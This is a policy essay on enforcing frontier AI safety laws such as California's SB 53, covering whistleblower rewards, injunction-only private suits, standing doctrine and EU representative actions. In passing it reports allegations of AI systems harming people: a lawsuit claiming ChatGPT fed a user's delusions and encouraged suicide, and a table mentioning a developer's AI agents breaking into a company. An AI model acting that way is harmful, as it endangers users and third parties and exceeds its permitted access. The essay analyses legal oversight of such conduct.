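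About 25 percent of the SEC's whistleblower award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work there, and one firm's clients received a fifth of the total, according to News From The States' *Kansas professor urges greater federal transparency, oversight of corporate whistleblower programs*. A similar program at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, paid nearly two-thirds of its award money to one firm's clients.

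These figures don't prove favoritism, since former officials know what a useful tip looks like and people with strong evidence probably seek them out. Outsiders can't tell skill from favoritism because the agencies disclose so little. Platt accepts that whistleblowers need anonymity, but he told the University of Kansas School of Law (2022) that the agencies also use it to hide embarrassing information. His summary on the Columbia Law School Blue Sky Blog (2022) mentions a $14 million award to Carson Block, an investor who bets against companies' shares. The SEC's staff had concluded that Block did not qualify. His lawyer was a former SEC official who had dominated the program for a decade.

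An attorney general who ran a reward program for frontier AI would probably find it harder to keep whistleblowers' identities secret. The office might pay one award in a year, for a tip about one of a few companies, so almost any published detail could identify the whistleblower. It could reduce the problem by publishing totals for several years at once, including the amount paid to each law firm's clients.

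### Do rewards expose or prevent wrongdoing?

Much of the best evidence comes from the False Claims Act, under which the whistleblower sues, so it only partly applies to programs in which the state sues.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions in that period raised whistleblowers' expected rewards in some parts of the country. The paper compares the affected courts with the rest before and after each decision. Where expected rewards grew, the number of suits rose by 6.9 percent and the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit.

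The share of suits the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent, which suggests that bigger rewards didn't mainly attract people with hopeless claims. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. Still, the longer investigations might partly reflect a growing backlog, and most suits didn't succeed. In an earlier version of the work, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30 percent had settled.

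Dey and her colleagues also found that more than a third of the whistleblowers alleged that their employer had fired them, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. In the long run, the whistleblowers' incomes were about 8.6 percent, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar coworkers. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighborhood, so they would have missed any drop in income for someone who lost a job but didn't move.

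Rewards may matter most for the wrongdoing they prevent. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined four kinds of alleged Medicare fraud that led to dozens of suits against hundreds of companies. For each kind, he estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by combining its spending on similar treatments that the suits didn't concern. The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimated they saved Medicare a further $18.9 billion in the five years after the whistleblowers filed. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018.

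Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so an average suit presumably saves much less. A share of the penalty can also be a poor measure of what information is worth, because in his cases the public gained about ten times as much from deterrence as from the settlements that determined the whistleblowers' pay.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied the SEC program. Dodd-Frank applied to nearly all public companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group. But some states already paid people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so the new federal rewards changed less for those companies. Relative to them, the likelihood of fraud at other companies fell by 12 to 22 percent.

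Berger and Lee measured fraud with a score that estimates from a company's accounts how likely the company is to have manipulated them. They therefore found fewer suspicious accounts, which may not mean fewer frauds. They acknowledge in their summary that they did not assess the program's costs. Among the state laws they studied, those that offered whistleblowers more money deterred more, which fits the finding of Dey and her colleagues. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, who surveyed the research in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, call the evidence "rather encouraging".

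Rewards would probably attract reports about frontier developers too, but AI cases may be harder to judge. A billing clerk usually knows whether a hospital performed the treatment it charged for, while the employees who assessed GPT-5.3-Codex may have honestly disagreed about whether it had long-range autonomy. Even if an insider had given the attorney general the test results, the office would still have had to decide whether they showed that autonomy.

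### What SB 53 offers an employee

SB 53 does not pay anyone for a tip. It tries instead to protect employees from the consequences of reporting one.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general labor law already bars frontier developers from punishing any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law.

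SB 53's definition of a protected whistleblower is vague. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The definition also leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire to test their models. Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer might still get some contractors covered.

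A covered employee can report to the attorney general (who runs a hotline), a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. It must tell the employee each month what it has done about the report, and every quarter it must share the reports with its directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses.

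SB 53 protects an employee who reports a violation with only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the law. An OpenAI employee who thought the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore have reported that they were missing and still been protected, even if a court later accepted the company's reading of the framework. SB 53 also forbids contracts that would stop covered employees from making such reports. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained about restrictive exit agreements, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

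An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's own penalty is weaker, since the Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum fine for breaking its own safety framework.

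It is less clear what happens to a report after it reaches the attorney general. The law requires the company to send the employee monthly updates but does not require the same of the state. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals for the employee reports the office has reviewed. These totals should give the first public evidence of whether insiders are using the channel. The office may have to keep them very general, though, because details of a report about a company's only safety team could identify the person who sent it.

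### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide but offers no reward. Current and former employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and recover damages, according to Coons's office (2025). They would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. The court could award double back pay.

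That formula may leave out much of what an employee stands to lose. In its list of proposed amendments, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, asks for the bill to cover company shares explicitly. It also wants fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

Congress has come closer to paying whistleblowers in a related area, the smuggling of AI chips to China. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Senator Mike Rounds's office. The bill copies much of the SEC program. The text in the Congressional Record, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of any fine it collected because of the tip.

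The bill improves on the SEC program in several ways. It has no $1 million threshold. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and, if it was, open an investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation. The department could bar people who repeatedly sent tips that weren't credible, which the SEC's rule on frivolous award claims does not do. Whistleblowers would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to get an award.

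The bill generally denies awards to people who handle compliance or internal audits for the company they report, unless, for example, 120 days have passed since they raised the problem internally. The rule sensibly aims to stop them from keeping problems from the company so they can collect an award, but it would cause trouble in an AI law. At a frontier developer, they may be the only people who know that a test never took place, and four months is a long time to wait if the company has already released the model.

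The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), lawmakers from both parties were pushing in November 2026 to add three chip-control bills to the annual defense bill, and the reward bill was not one of them.

### Why a share of the penalty is too little

California could copy the SEC program by amending SB 53, but a percentage of the penalty would be worth little. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which would limit a whistleblower to between $100,000 and $300,000 for one violation. If California also copied the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, the whistleblower would get nothing unless the state proved at least two violations in the same case.

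The table applies the same percentages to other penalties. The export example uses a $100 million shipment because, according to Lawfare, several smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved more than that. Federal law allows a fine of twice the value of the transaction.

| Violation | Largest penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
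| A repeat violation under New York's signed law | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| A first violation under New York's first draft, by a developer with $1 billion in computing costs | $50 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Smuggling a $100 million shipment of chips | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer earns $500,000 a year and would forfeit $1 million in shares by leaving now. The engineer thinks there is a one in three chance of being fired after reporting a breach, about the rate that Dey and her colleagues found. Finding an equivalent job would take a year, so being fired would cost the engineer $1.5 million. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $500,000.

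If the tip has a one in four chance of leading to the maximum penalty for one violation, even a 30 percent reward is worth only $75,000 on average. The penalty would have to be about $6.7 million for the engineer to break even. These figures are illustrative, since some engineers have far more than $1 million in shares to lose and others could find a new job in a week.

Anonymity makes retaliation less likely. If it cut the engineer's risk of losing the job to one in ten, the expected cost would fall to $150,000, and a penalty of $2 million would be enough. But anonymity protects less in a small team. If only five people saw the results of a test, the company may guess who reported them even if the tip came through a lawyer.

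Many people would report a serious danger without any payment, and good protection against retaliation reduces what the reward has to cover. A reward of $300,000 might persuade someone who was inclined to report but worried about paying for a lawyer, but it would be unlikely to persuade an undecided, well-paid engineer.

A percentage reward can also encourage people to wait. In experiments with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that knowing about Dodd-Frank's rewards seemed to make people more inclined to delay reporting. Some participants were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the size of the fraud or to the sanctions. Someone who thinks a bigger offense brings a bigger reward has a reason to let the offense grow. Such delay would work against the purpose of a safety law, which is to get a missing safeguard reported before anyone is hurt.

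An employee might receive a larger reward under the existing SEC program if the company had misled investors about its safety measures, because the sanctions in a securities case can be far larger than SB 53's. But the employee would need evidence of the deception, and many skipped tests are unrelated to anything the company tells investors.

### A fixed award fund

A state could pay whistleblowers fixed awards from a dedicated fund instead of a share of each penalty. The SEC already pays its whistleblower awards from a separate account, the Investor Protection Fund, which held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025. Earlier payments from wrongdoers fill the fund, so awards don't reduce the money meant for defrauded investors. Virginia also has a standing Fraud and Abuse Whistle Blower Reward Fund and publishes a yearly report on its activities.

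A fund for frontier AI couldn't rely on penalties, at least at first, because California has not yet announced any under SB 53. The chip-smuggling bill deals with the same problem by letting the Commerce Department cover the early costs from its existing budget. The legislature could instead charge each large frontier developer a yearly fee. Ten developers paying $1 million each would raise $10 million a year.

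At the original one-in-three risk of losing the job, the engineer would break even with a $2 million award, and the fund could pay five such awards a year. The size of the award would no longer depend on SB 53's penalty cap or on how a court counted violations. The state could also pay when a case produced no penalty, for instance when the developer agreed to run the missing test. California's suit against OpenAI relies mainly on laws other than SB 53, so the fund would need to cover any successful case that a tip led to.

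The size of the reward could depend on when the tip arrives. An attorney general might pay $2 million for a tip received before a model's release and $500,000 for one received six months after it. This would give people a reason to report a skipped test while the company could still run it before release.

Large fixed awards would attract more bad tips as well as good ones. The perjury rule in the chip bill and a ban on repeat offenders would help. Paying $2 million for a tip about a minor paperwork error would be a poor use of the fund, so the law would have to limit the top awards to serious breaches, and someone would have to judge which ones qualified. The legislature would also have to decide whether to pay outsiders, as the SEC does when it accepts a tipster's own analysis. Paying them would raise the same problem with automated claims as a qui tam law.

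Rewards cannot make an unwilling attorney general sue, and whistleblowers will stop coming forward if the office ignores them or refuses to pay. With deadlines like those in the chip bill, they would at least know when to expect an answer. A legislature could also reward whistleblowers when another authority uses their information to bring a case, as the SEC does for certain related cases. If California did this, an engineer whose tip the state's attorney general did not pursue could still earn an award if New York's attorney general used it to enforce the RAISE Act. SB 53 lets California's attorney general pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it does not clearly allow the office to send them to another state.

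## Private suits that can win only a court order

A whistleblower's tip achieves little if the attorney general ignores it. A private suit for a court order lets plaintiffs act without the attorney general, but they can't collect damages or any share of a penalty. Plaintiffs who win can usually still recover their legal fees.

SB 53 already lets safety employees who suffer retaliation sue for a court order. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a judge must grant the order if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend it. A legislature could let outsiders bring similar suits to enforce the safety duties themselves.

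### What a judge could order

The mildest order would require a developer to publish a missing document, such as its framework or the report that SB 53 requires with each new model. The company could still redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. A judge could therefore read the full version in private and decide whether the redactions were necessary.

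A judge could also order a developer to do what its framework promises, such as running a test it skipped. As with a right to cure, the order would have to hold the developer to the framework in force at the time of the breach, because SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the changes with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 makes a developer describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it does not require outside audits. A judge who found a breach might still appoint an independent monitor to check the company's compliance. The most drastic order would suspend a model's release until the developer put a promised safeguard in place.

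A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, but California's ordinary contempt fine is at most $1,000. Judges can also jail a person until they perform an act within their power, though they would hesitate to jail an AI executive for not running a test. Under the Unfair Competition Law, public officials can collect up to $6,000 a day from someone who intentionally violates an injunction. That is at most about $2.2 million a year, which a large developer could easily pay. An AI law that relied on injunctions would need a larger daily penalty, perhaps one tied to revenue.

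### Getting an order in time

A plaintiff who can't wait for a trial needs a preliminary injunction. Under the federal test, set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardships must favor the plaintiff, and the order must serve the public interest. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. Requiring likely harm is a serious obstacle for an AI safety suit, because a skipped test may make a disaster more probable without making it likely.

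When deciding whether to issue an order before trial, California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, which helps a plaintiff who can easily prove that a test never took place but can't prove what it would have found.

To win a final injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show an irreparable injury that money can't remedy, and must again satisfy the judge about hardship and the public interest. In California, the plaintiff must generally prove the violation and show that it is likely to continue or happen again. A developer that runs the missing test before trial can argue that the court has nothing left to order.

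In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff whose suit merely prompts the defendant to change its behavior has not won, and so can't recover attorney's fees under most federal statutes. California courts do award fees in that situation if the suit had merit and the plaintiff first tried to settle. The California rule would work better for AI, because under the federal rule a company could wait until it was sued, run the test the law requires, and leave the watchdog to pay its own lawyers.

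In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but usually not an order to refrain from doing it. An order to run a test could therefore be delayed for years, while an order not to release the model took effect at once. The legislature avoided this problem for whistleblowers and could do the same for safety tests.

A court's power to delay a release also weakens the claim that order-only suits are harmless. If a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day, a 30-day suspension would cost the company $150 million, or 150 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that saw a one in ten chance of such an order would pay up to $15 million to avoid the risk, on top of the defense costs in the earlier settlement example.

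Plaintiffs must normally post a bond before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to compensate the defendant if the order proves mistaken. No nonprofit could post a $150 million bond. Judges sometimes set a token bond in public-interest cases, but that leaves the company unprotected. A legislature could avoid both problems by letting only the attorney general seek suspensions and limiting private plaintiffs to orders that cost the company less.

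A current case shows how much a plaintiff can ask for without asking for money. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include using AI systems to improve themselves and developing superintelligence, and that no court had ruled on the allegations.

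The plaintiffs quote the companies' executives on the danger of human extinction, which is unusual evidence of irreparable harm, but a judge would have to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a certain and enormous loss to five companies. A suit under SB 53 would be much narrower, because the law lets companies build more capable models and holds them to the precautions they chose. Public enforcers have also asked for sweeping orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

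### Disability-access suits

The United States has tested private suits for court orders on a large scale. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, passed in 1990, requires shops, hotels, restaurants and other businesses open to the public to be accessible to people with disabilities. Private plaintiffs can win only an injunction and legal fees, while the Justice Department can also seek damages and penalties.

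Limiting plaintiffs to a court order did not keep the number of suits down. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses in ADA Title III cases, counted 2,722 of these suits in federal courts in 2013 and a record 11,452 in 2021 (Vu, Launey and Ryan, 2025). From 2022 to 2025 the total stayed between 8,000 and 9,000 a year, with 8,667 in 2025 (Ryan, *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*). Plaintiffs filed 5,006 in the first half of 2026, and Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) expect more than 10,000 for the year if the trend continues.

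Many of these suits may be justified. A person who uses a wheelchair can meet dozens of real barriers in a month, and the Justice Department can't inspect every restaurant. But much of the litigation comes from a few people. One of them, Chris Langer, had filed nearly 2,000 such suits by the time the Ninth Circuit considered his case about a San Diego parking lot in 2023. The court held that this record did not prevent him from suing.

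Lawyers can also find violations remotely. Plaintiffs filed 3,117 federal suits over inaccessible websites in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024 and more than a third of all Title III cases (Launey and Vu 2026). Seyfarth attributed the 2024 numbers in significant part to a single law firm. Anyone who can check a website for missing image captions can send the same complaint to hundreds of companies, and software makes this easier. Seyfarth's *Federal Pro Se ADA Title III And FHA Lawsuit Numbers Surge* (2025) suggests that AI is probably behind a rise in suits by people without lawyers.

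State damages make the record of federal disability suits harder to interpret. In California, a violation of the federal disability law also violates the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which awards at least $4,000 per violation, and many plaintiffs added that claim to their federal suits. After the Ninth Circuit encouraged federal judges to decline the state claims, federal filings in California fell by more than half in 2022, enough to explain the national decline that year. Many of the plaintiffs went to state court instead, although they could still have sought an injunction and fees in federal court, which suggests that they also wanted damages.

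Florida has no comparable fixed award for access violations, yet it consistently ranks among the top three states for federal filings, with well over a thousand a year. The prospect of fees and the cost of defending even a simple case seem to be enough to sustain a litigation business there. California's experience suggests that damages make that business larger.

Efforts to discipline the lawyers have had mixed results. California charges an extra $1,000 filing fee to people who bring ten or more building-access suits in a year. In 2022 the district attorneys of Los Angeles and San Francisco sued Potter Handy, a law firm that had filed thousands of cases, accusing it of lying about its clients' plans to return to the businesses. The courts dismissed the suit because California law protects statements lawyers make in litigation, even false ones.

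The website cases are the closest warning for a frontier AI law because safety frameworks, like websites, are public. A legislature could limit private suits to failures that matter for catastrophic risk, so that a missing date in a report would not support a claim for fees.

### California's Proposition 64

California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, even if the practice they challenged had not affected them. Private plaintiffs could win an injunction and restitution (the return of money the defendant had wrongly taken), but not damages. For a plaintiff who had lost nothing, this was close to a suit that could win only a court order.

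The law's most notorious users were the lawyers of the Trevor Law Group, who searched public records for violations by auto repair shops, many of them minor violations, and named the shops as defendants. The firm sent thousands of letters demanding payment to avoid a suit, and many companies paid even though most of the alleged infractions were frivolous, according to the Orange County Business Journal. Dorsey's *Proposition 64 Seeks to Eliminate Frivolous Laws* (2004) puts the typical demand in such cases at a few thousand dollars.

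The letters worked because hiring a lawyer would have cost a garage more than settling, so the limits on what a court could award hardly mattered. Settling also gave a garage little protection against further suits because, as Dorsey explains, another plaintiff, or even the same one, could sue over the same practice. An AI law could prevent these repeat suits by making a court-approved settlement binding on later private plaintiffs.

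Attorney General Bill Lockyer sued the Trevor Law Group under the same law the firm had been using, and its three partners gave up their law licenses in 2003. Legislators introduced 14 bills in 2003 and 2004 to change the rule that had made the scheme possible, but none passed. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce then put the issue on the ballot, according to Mondaq's *California Prop 64 Reins In Victimless Unfair Competition Consumer Lawsuits*.

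Since voters approved Proposition 64 in November 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Anyone suing on behalf of others must also meet the requirements for a class action (Gornick, Meier and Unger 2004, *Proposition 64*). Public officials can still sue without showing any loss.

The measure also stopped plaintiffs very different from the Trevor Law Group. An advocacy group, Californians for Disability Rights, had sued the department store chain Mervyn's for leaving too little room between displays for customers in wheelchairs, but did not claim to have lost anything. In *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's, LLC* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the new rule to the case, although the group had filed it two years before the vote. Consumer Watchdog, which had opposed the measure, complained that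 it took away public-interest groups' power to stop illegal business practices.

Consumer Watchdog also argues that large companies drove the campaign while small business owners appeared in its advertisements. That is a fair criticism of how the campaign presented itself, though the demands on small businesses were real. Requiring an injury is a crude way to stop such demands. It bars both a lawyer with a list of garages and a disability group from suing, but allows anyone who has bought the product to sue.

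### Who has standing

The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court has read that limit as setting three requirements for standing to sue. The plaintiff must have an actual or imminent injury that is concrete and personal, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from certain duties to protect endangered species abroad. The statute let "any person" sue. Two members had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see threatened animals and hoped to go back, but had no definite plans. The Court held that this was not an imminent injury, and that Congress could not give everyone a right to sue merely to make the government obey the law.

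*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar reasoning to a private company. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and other security threats. The Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages because nobody outside the company had seen the false alert.

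The *TransUnion* opinion leaves some room for order-only suits. Under it, a person at risk of future harm may seek an injunction to prevent that harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A resident suing over a skipped safety test would have to show that the missing test put them in particular at such a risk. A risk that everyone on Earth shares equally is a poor fit for a rule that requires a personal injury. Environmental plaintiffs often succeed because they use a specific polluted place, such as a river they swim in, but the risks from an AI model are usually not tied to a place. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts in September 2026 about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

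It has also become harder for organizations to sue in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors' groups to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug, holding that a group can't create standing by spending money to oppose something it dislikes. The Midas Project's research into GPT-5.3-Codex would probably not count as an injury under that rule.

State courts don't have to follow federal standing decisions. California's constitution has no case-or-controversy clause, so its legislature can let people sue without any injury, as it did under the Unfair Competition Law until voters changed that law in 2004. Illinois courts have let people sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. New York's courts are stricter and often require a harm different from the public's, at least in disputes about land use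 and the environment, so a New York AI law would need to grant standing explicitly.

A developer can't easily escape a state suit by moving it to federal court. If the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the judge would normally have to send the case back.

### Could private plaintiffs already enforce SB 53?

Private plaintiffs, like the state, can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, even if the other statute gives them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a supermarket chain under the law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the ban on such sales was part of the criminal code.

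A year later, in *Cel-Tech*, the same court held that a plaintiff can't use the Unfair Competition Law if another statute actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. A statute doesn't bar the suit merely by failing to provide for a private one. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers base Unfair Competition Law claims on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law itself.

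SB 53's wording therefore matters, because it lets only the attorney general sue to recover its "civil penalty" but does not reserve other kinds of action for that office. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can't win penalties anyway. California's legislators have written broader restrictions in other laws. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1748.83* reproduces a clause under which only listed public lawyers may bring any "action for a violation" of the chapter. The state's consumer privacy law goes further and bars people from using most of its provisions as the basis for a private suit under any other law.

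However, SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer could reply that the legislature would have had little reason to name the attorney general if any customer could enforce the same duties by another route. The private plaintiff has the better argument under the decided cases, but no court is known to have ruled on the question for SB 53.

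Such a plaintiff would still have to satisfy Proposition 64, but the necessary loss can be small. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed by Tech Justice Law in July 2026, a California man alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions during a manic episode and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His unfair-competition claim relies on a criminal law against encouraging suicide and rules against practicing medicine without a license. The loss he alleges for this claim is the price of his ChatGPT Plus subscription from May 2024 to June 2025, about $280 at $20 a month.

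On that basis, Lines asks for an injunction that would make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm, display warnings about psychological dependence, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The complaint also seeks damages for his injuries under other laws, so the suit as a whole is not limited to a court order. The unfair-competition claim does not rely on SB 53, which was not yet in force when the events took place. But if a court accepts that a subscription fee is enough to sue, a subscriber could try the same kind of claim over a broken safety promise.

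The subscriber would have to connect the fee to the breach. In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, since they would not otherwise have bought them. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a published safety framework could make the same argument, though few customers read safety frameworks. A lawyer quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that consumers would use SB 53's disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices.

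Nonprofits may be able to sue more easily. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping members deal with a policy the association considered unlawful. The court held that such time counts as lost property if the work served an existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. The four nonprofits suing the AI companies will probably need this rule. It might also have helped the Midas Project in February 2026, if its staff had dropped other work to respond to the alleged breach.

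Which duty the plaintiff borrows would matter too. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could have relied on that exemption if someone had challenged its statements about GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a plaintiff would do better to allege that the safeguards were missing.

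California judges can also decline to hear an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex policy or do a regulator's job. The request to freeze frontier development is vulnerable to that objection. A request that a company run a test it promised is much less vulnerable, because the company has already decided what the test should be.

### Compromises in Washington state and Europe

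Legislators have offered order-only suits as a compromise when they can't agree on private enforcement. Washington's senate passed a privacy bill in March 2021 that left enforcement to the attorney general. A house committee then rewrote it to let consumers sue for an injunction but not for damages. The two chambers still could not agree, and the bill died in April. Two years later, the state passed a narrower law on health data that lets consumers sue for damages if a violation has injured their business or property.

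The European Union limits who can sue as well as what they can win. Under the Representative Actions Directive, in force in national law since June 2023, member states designate "qualified entities", mostly consumer organizations, to sue companies over breaches of listed EU laws. An entity that wants to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. To sue in another member state, it must be a nonprofit with at least a year of public work for consumers, disclose its funding and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. A country may also require an entity to give the company two weeks to stop the practice before suing.

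These rules would make it hard for a rival to fund a suit in secret and would bar a newly created organization with no record from bringing one across a border. The loser generally pays the winner's costs, which discourages weak claims. The directive also lets entities seek compensation for consumers, but a state could copy only its rules on injunctions.

Article 110 of the AI Act added the act to the directive's list, so these suits can be brought over breaches of the act that harm, or may harm, consumers collectively. The table shows who could probably seek a court order over a developer's broken safety promise.

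| Possible plaintiff | US federal court | California's Unfair Competition Law | EU representative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident worried about a catastrophe | Very unlikely | No, because they have lost no money | Only through a qualified entity |
| Subscriber who relied on a false safety claim | Only if likely to be misled again | Probably | Only through a qualified entity |
| Company that a developer's AI agents broke into | Yes, if another intrusion is likely | Probably, if it lost money | No, because it is not a consumer |
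| Watchdog group that spent staff time on the breach | Unlikely | Possibly | Only if a member state has designated it |

Europe's system has an uncertainty much like California's. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A developer could argue that this rules out private suits over those duties. A consumer group could reply that Article 110 makes no exception for those duties. It could also point to the Digital Markets Act, which is on the same list even though the Commission is the only regulator that enforces it.

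A German case shows how quickly a qualified body can get a ruling. Meta planned to start training its AI models on May 27, 2025, using the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU. A consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, relying on privacy and digital-markets law. The court held a hearing on May 22. The next day, four days before the training was due to begin, it refused the request in a reasoned ruling, finding no breach on a preliminary view.

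## How the designs would work against frontier AI developers

The Cologne court could rule quickly partly because Meta had announced what it would do and when, whereas a frontier developer that skips a promised safeguard does not announce it. Frontier developers differ in several other ways from the hospitals, drugmakers and restaurants against which courts and agencies have tried the six designs.

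### What is unusual about these defendants

Frontier AI developers are few and rich. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would place its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Probably only a handful of American companies qualify. When nonprofits sued in November to halt frontier development, they named five defendants, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

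The demand letters that worked on California garages would not worry companies this large, and there are too few frontier developers for anyone to send the same complaint to thousands. But a frontier developer can outspend any watchdog group, so a design that leaves a nonprofit to litigate alone puts the nonprofit at a disadvantage.

The developers hold the best evidence. OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reports it, rested partly on its own tests and experts. The FRONTIER Act would give outside auditors access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but the developer could forbid them to copy documents and restrict their note-taking. If the bill's drafters are that cautious about auditors the company hires, a judge is unlikely to give the same documents to an outside plaintiff who is suing it.

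The harm from a frontier developer's violation is either spread over everyone or has not happened yet. California Attorney General Bonta argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Each person's share of that cost is too small to be worth a lawsuit. The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex had caused nobody any loss.

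Rivals have a motive to sue, as Musk's application to sue OpenAI showed. His company xAI has also taken a state to court over its AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But rivals might hold back, because if one persuaded a judge to read OpenAI's safety framework strictly, another judge might read that rival's own framework the same way.

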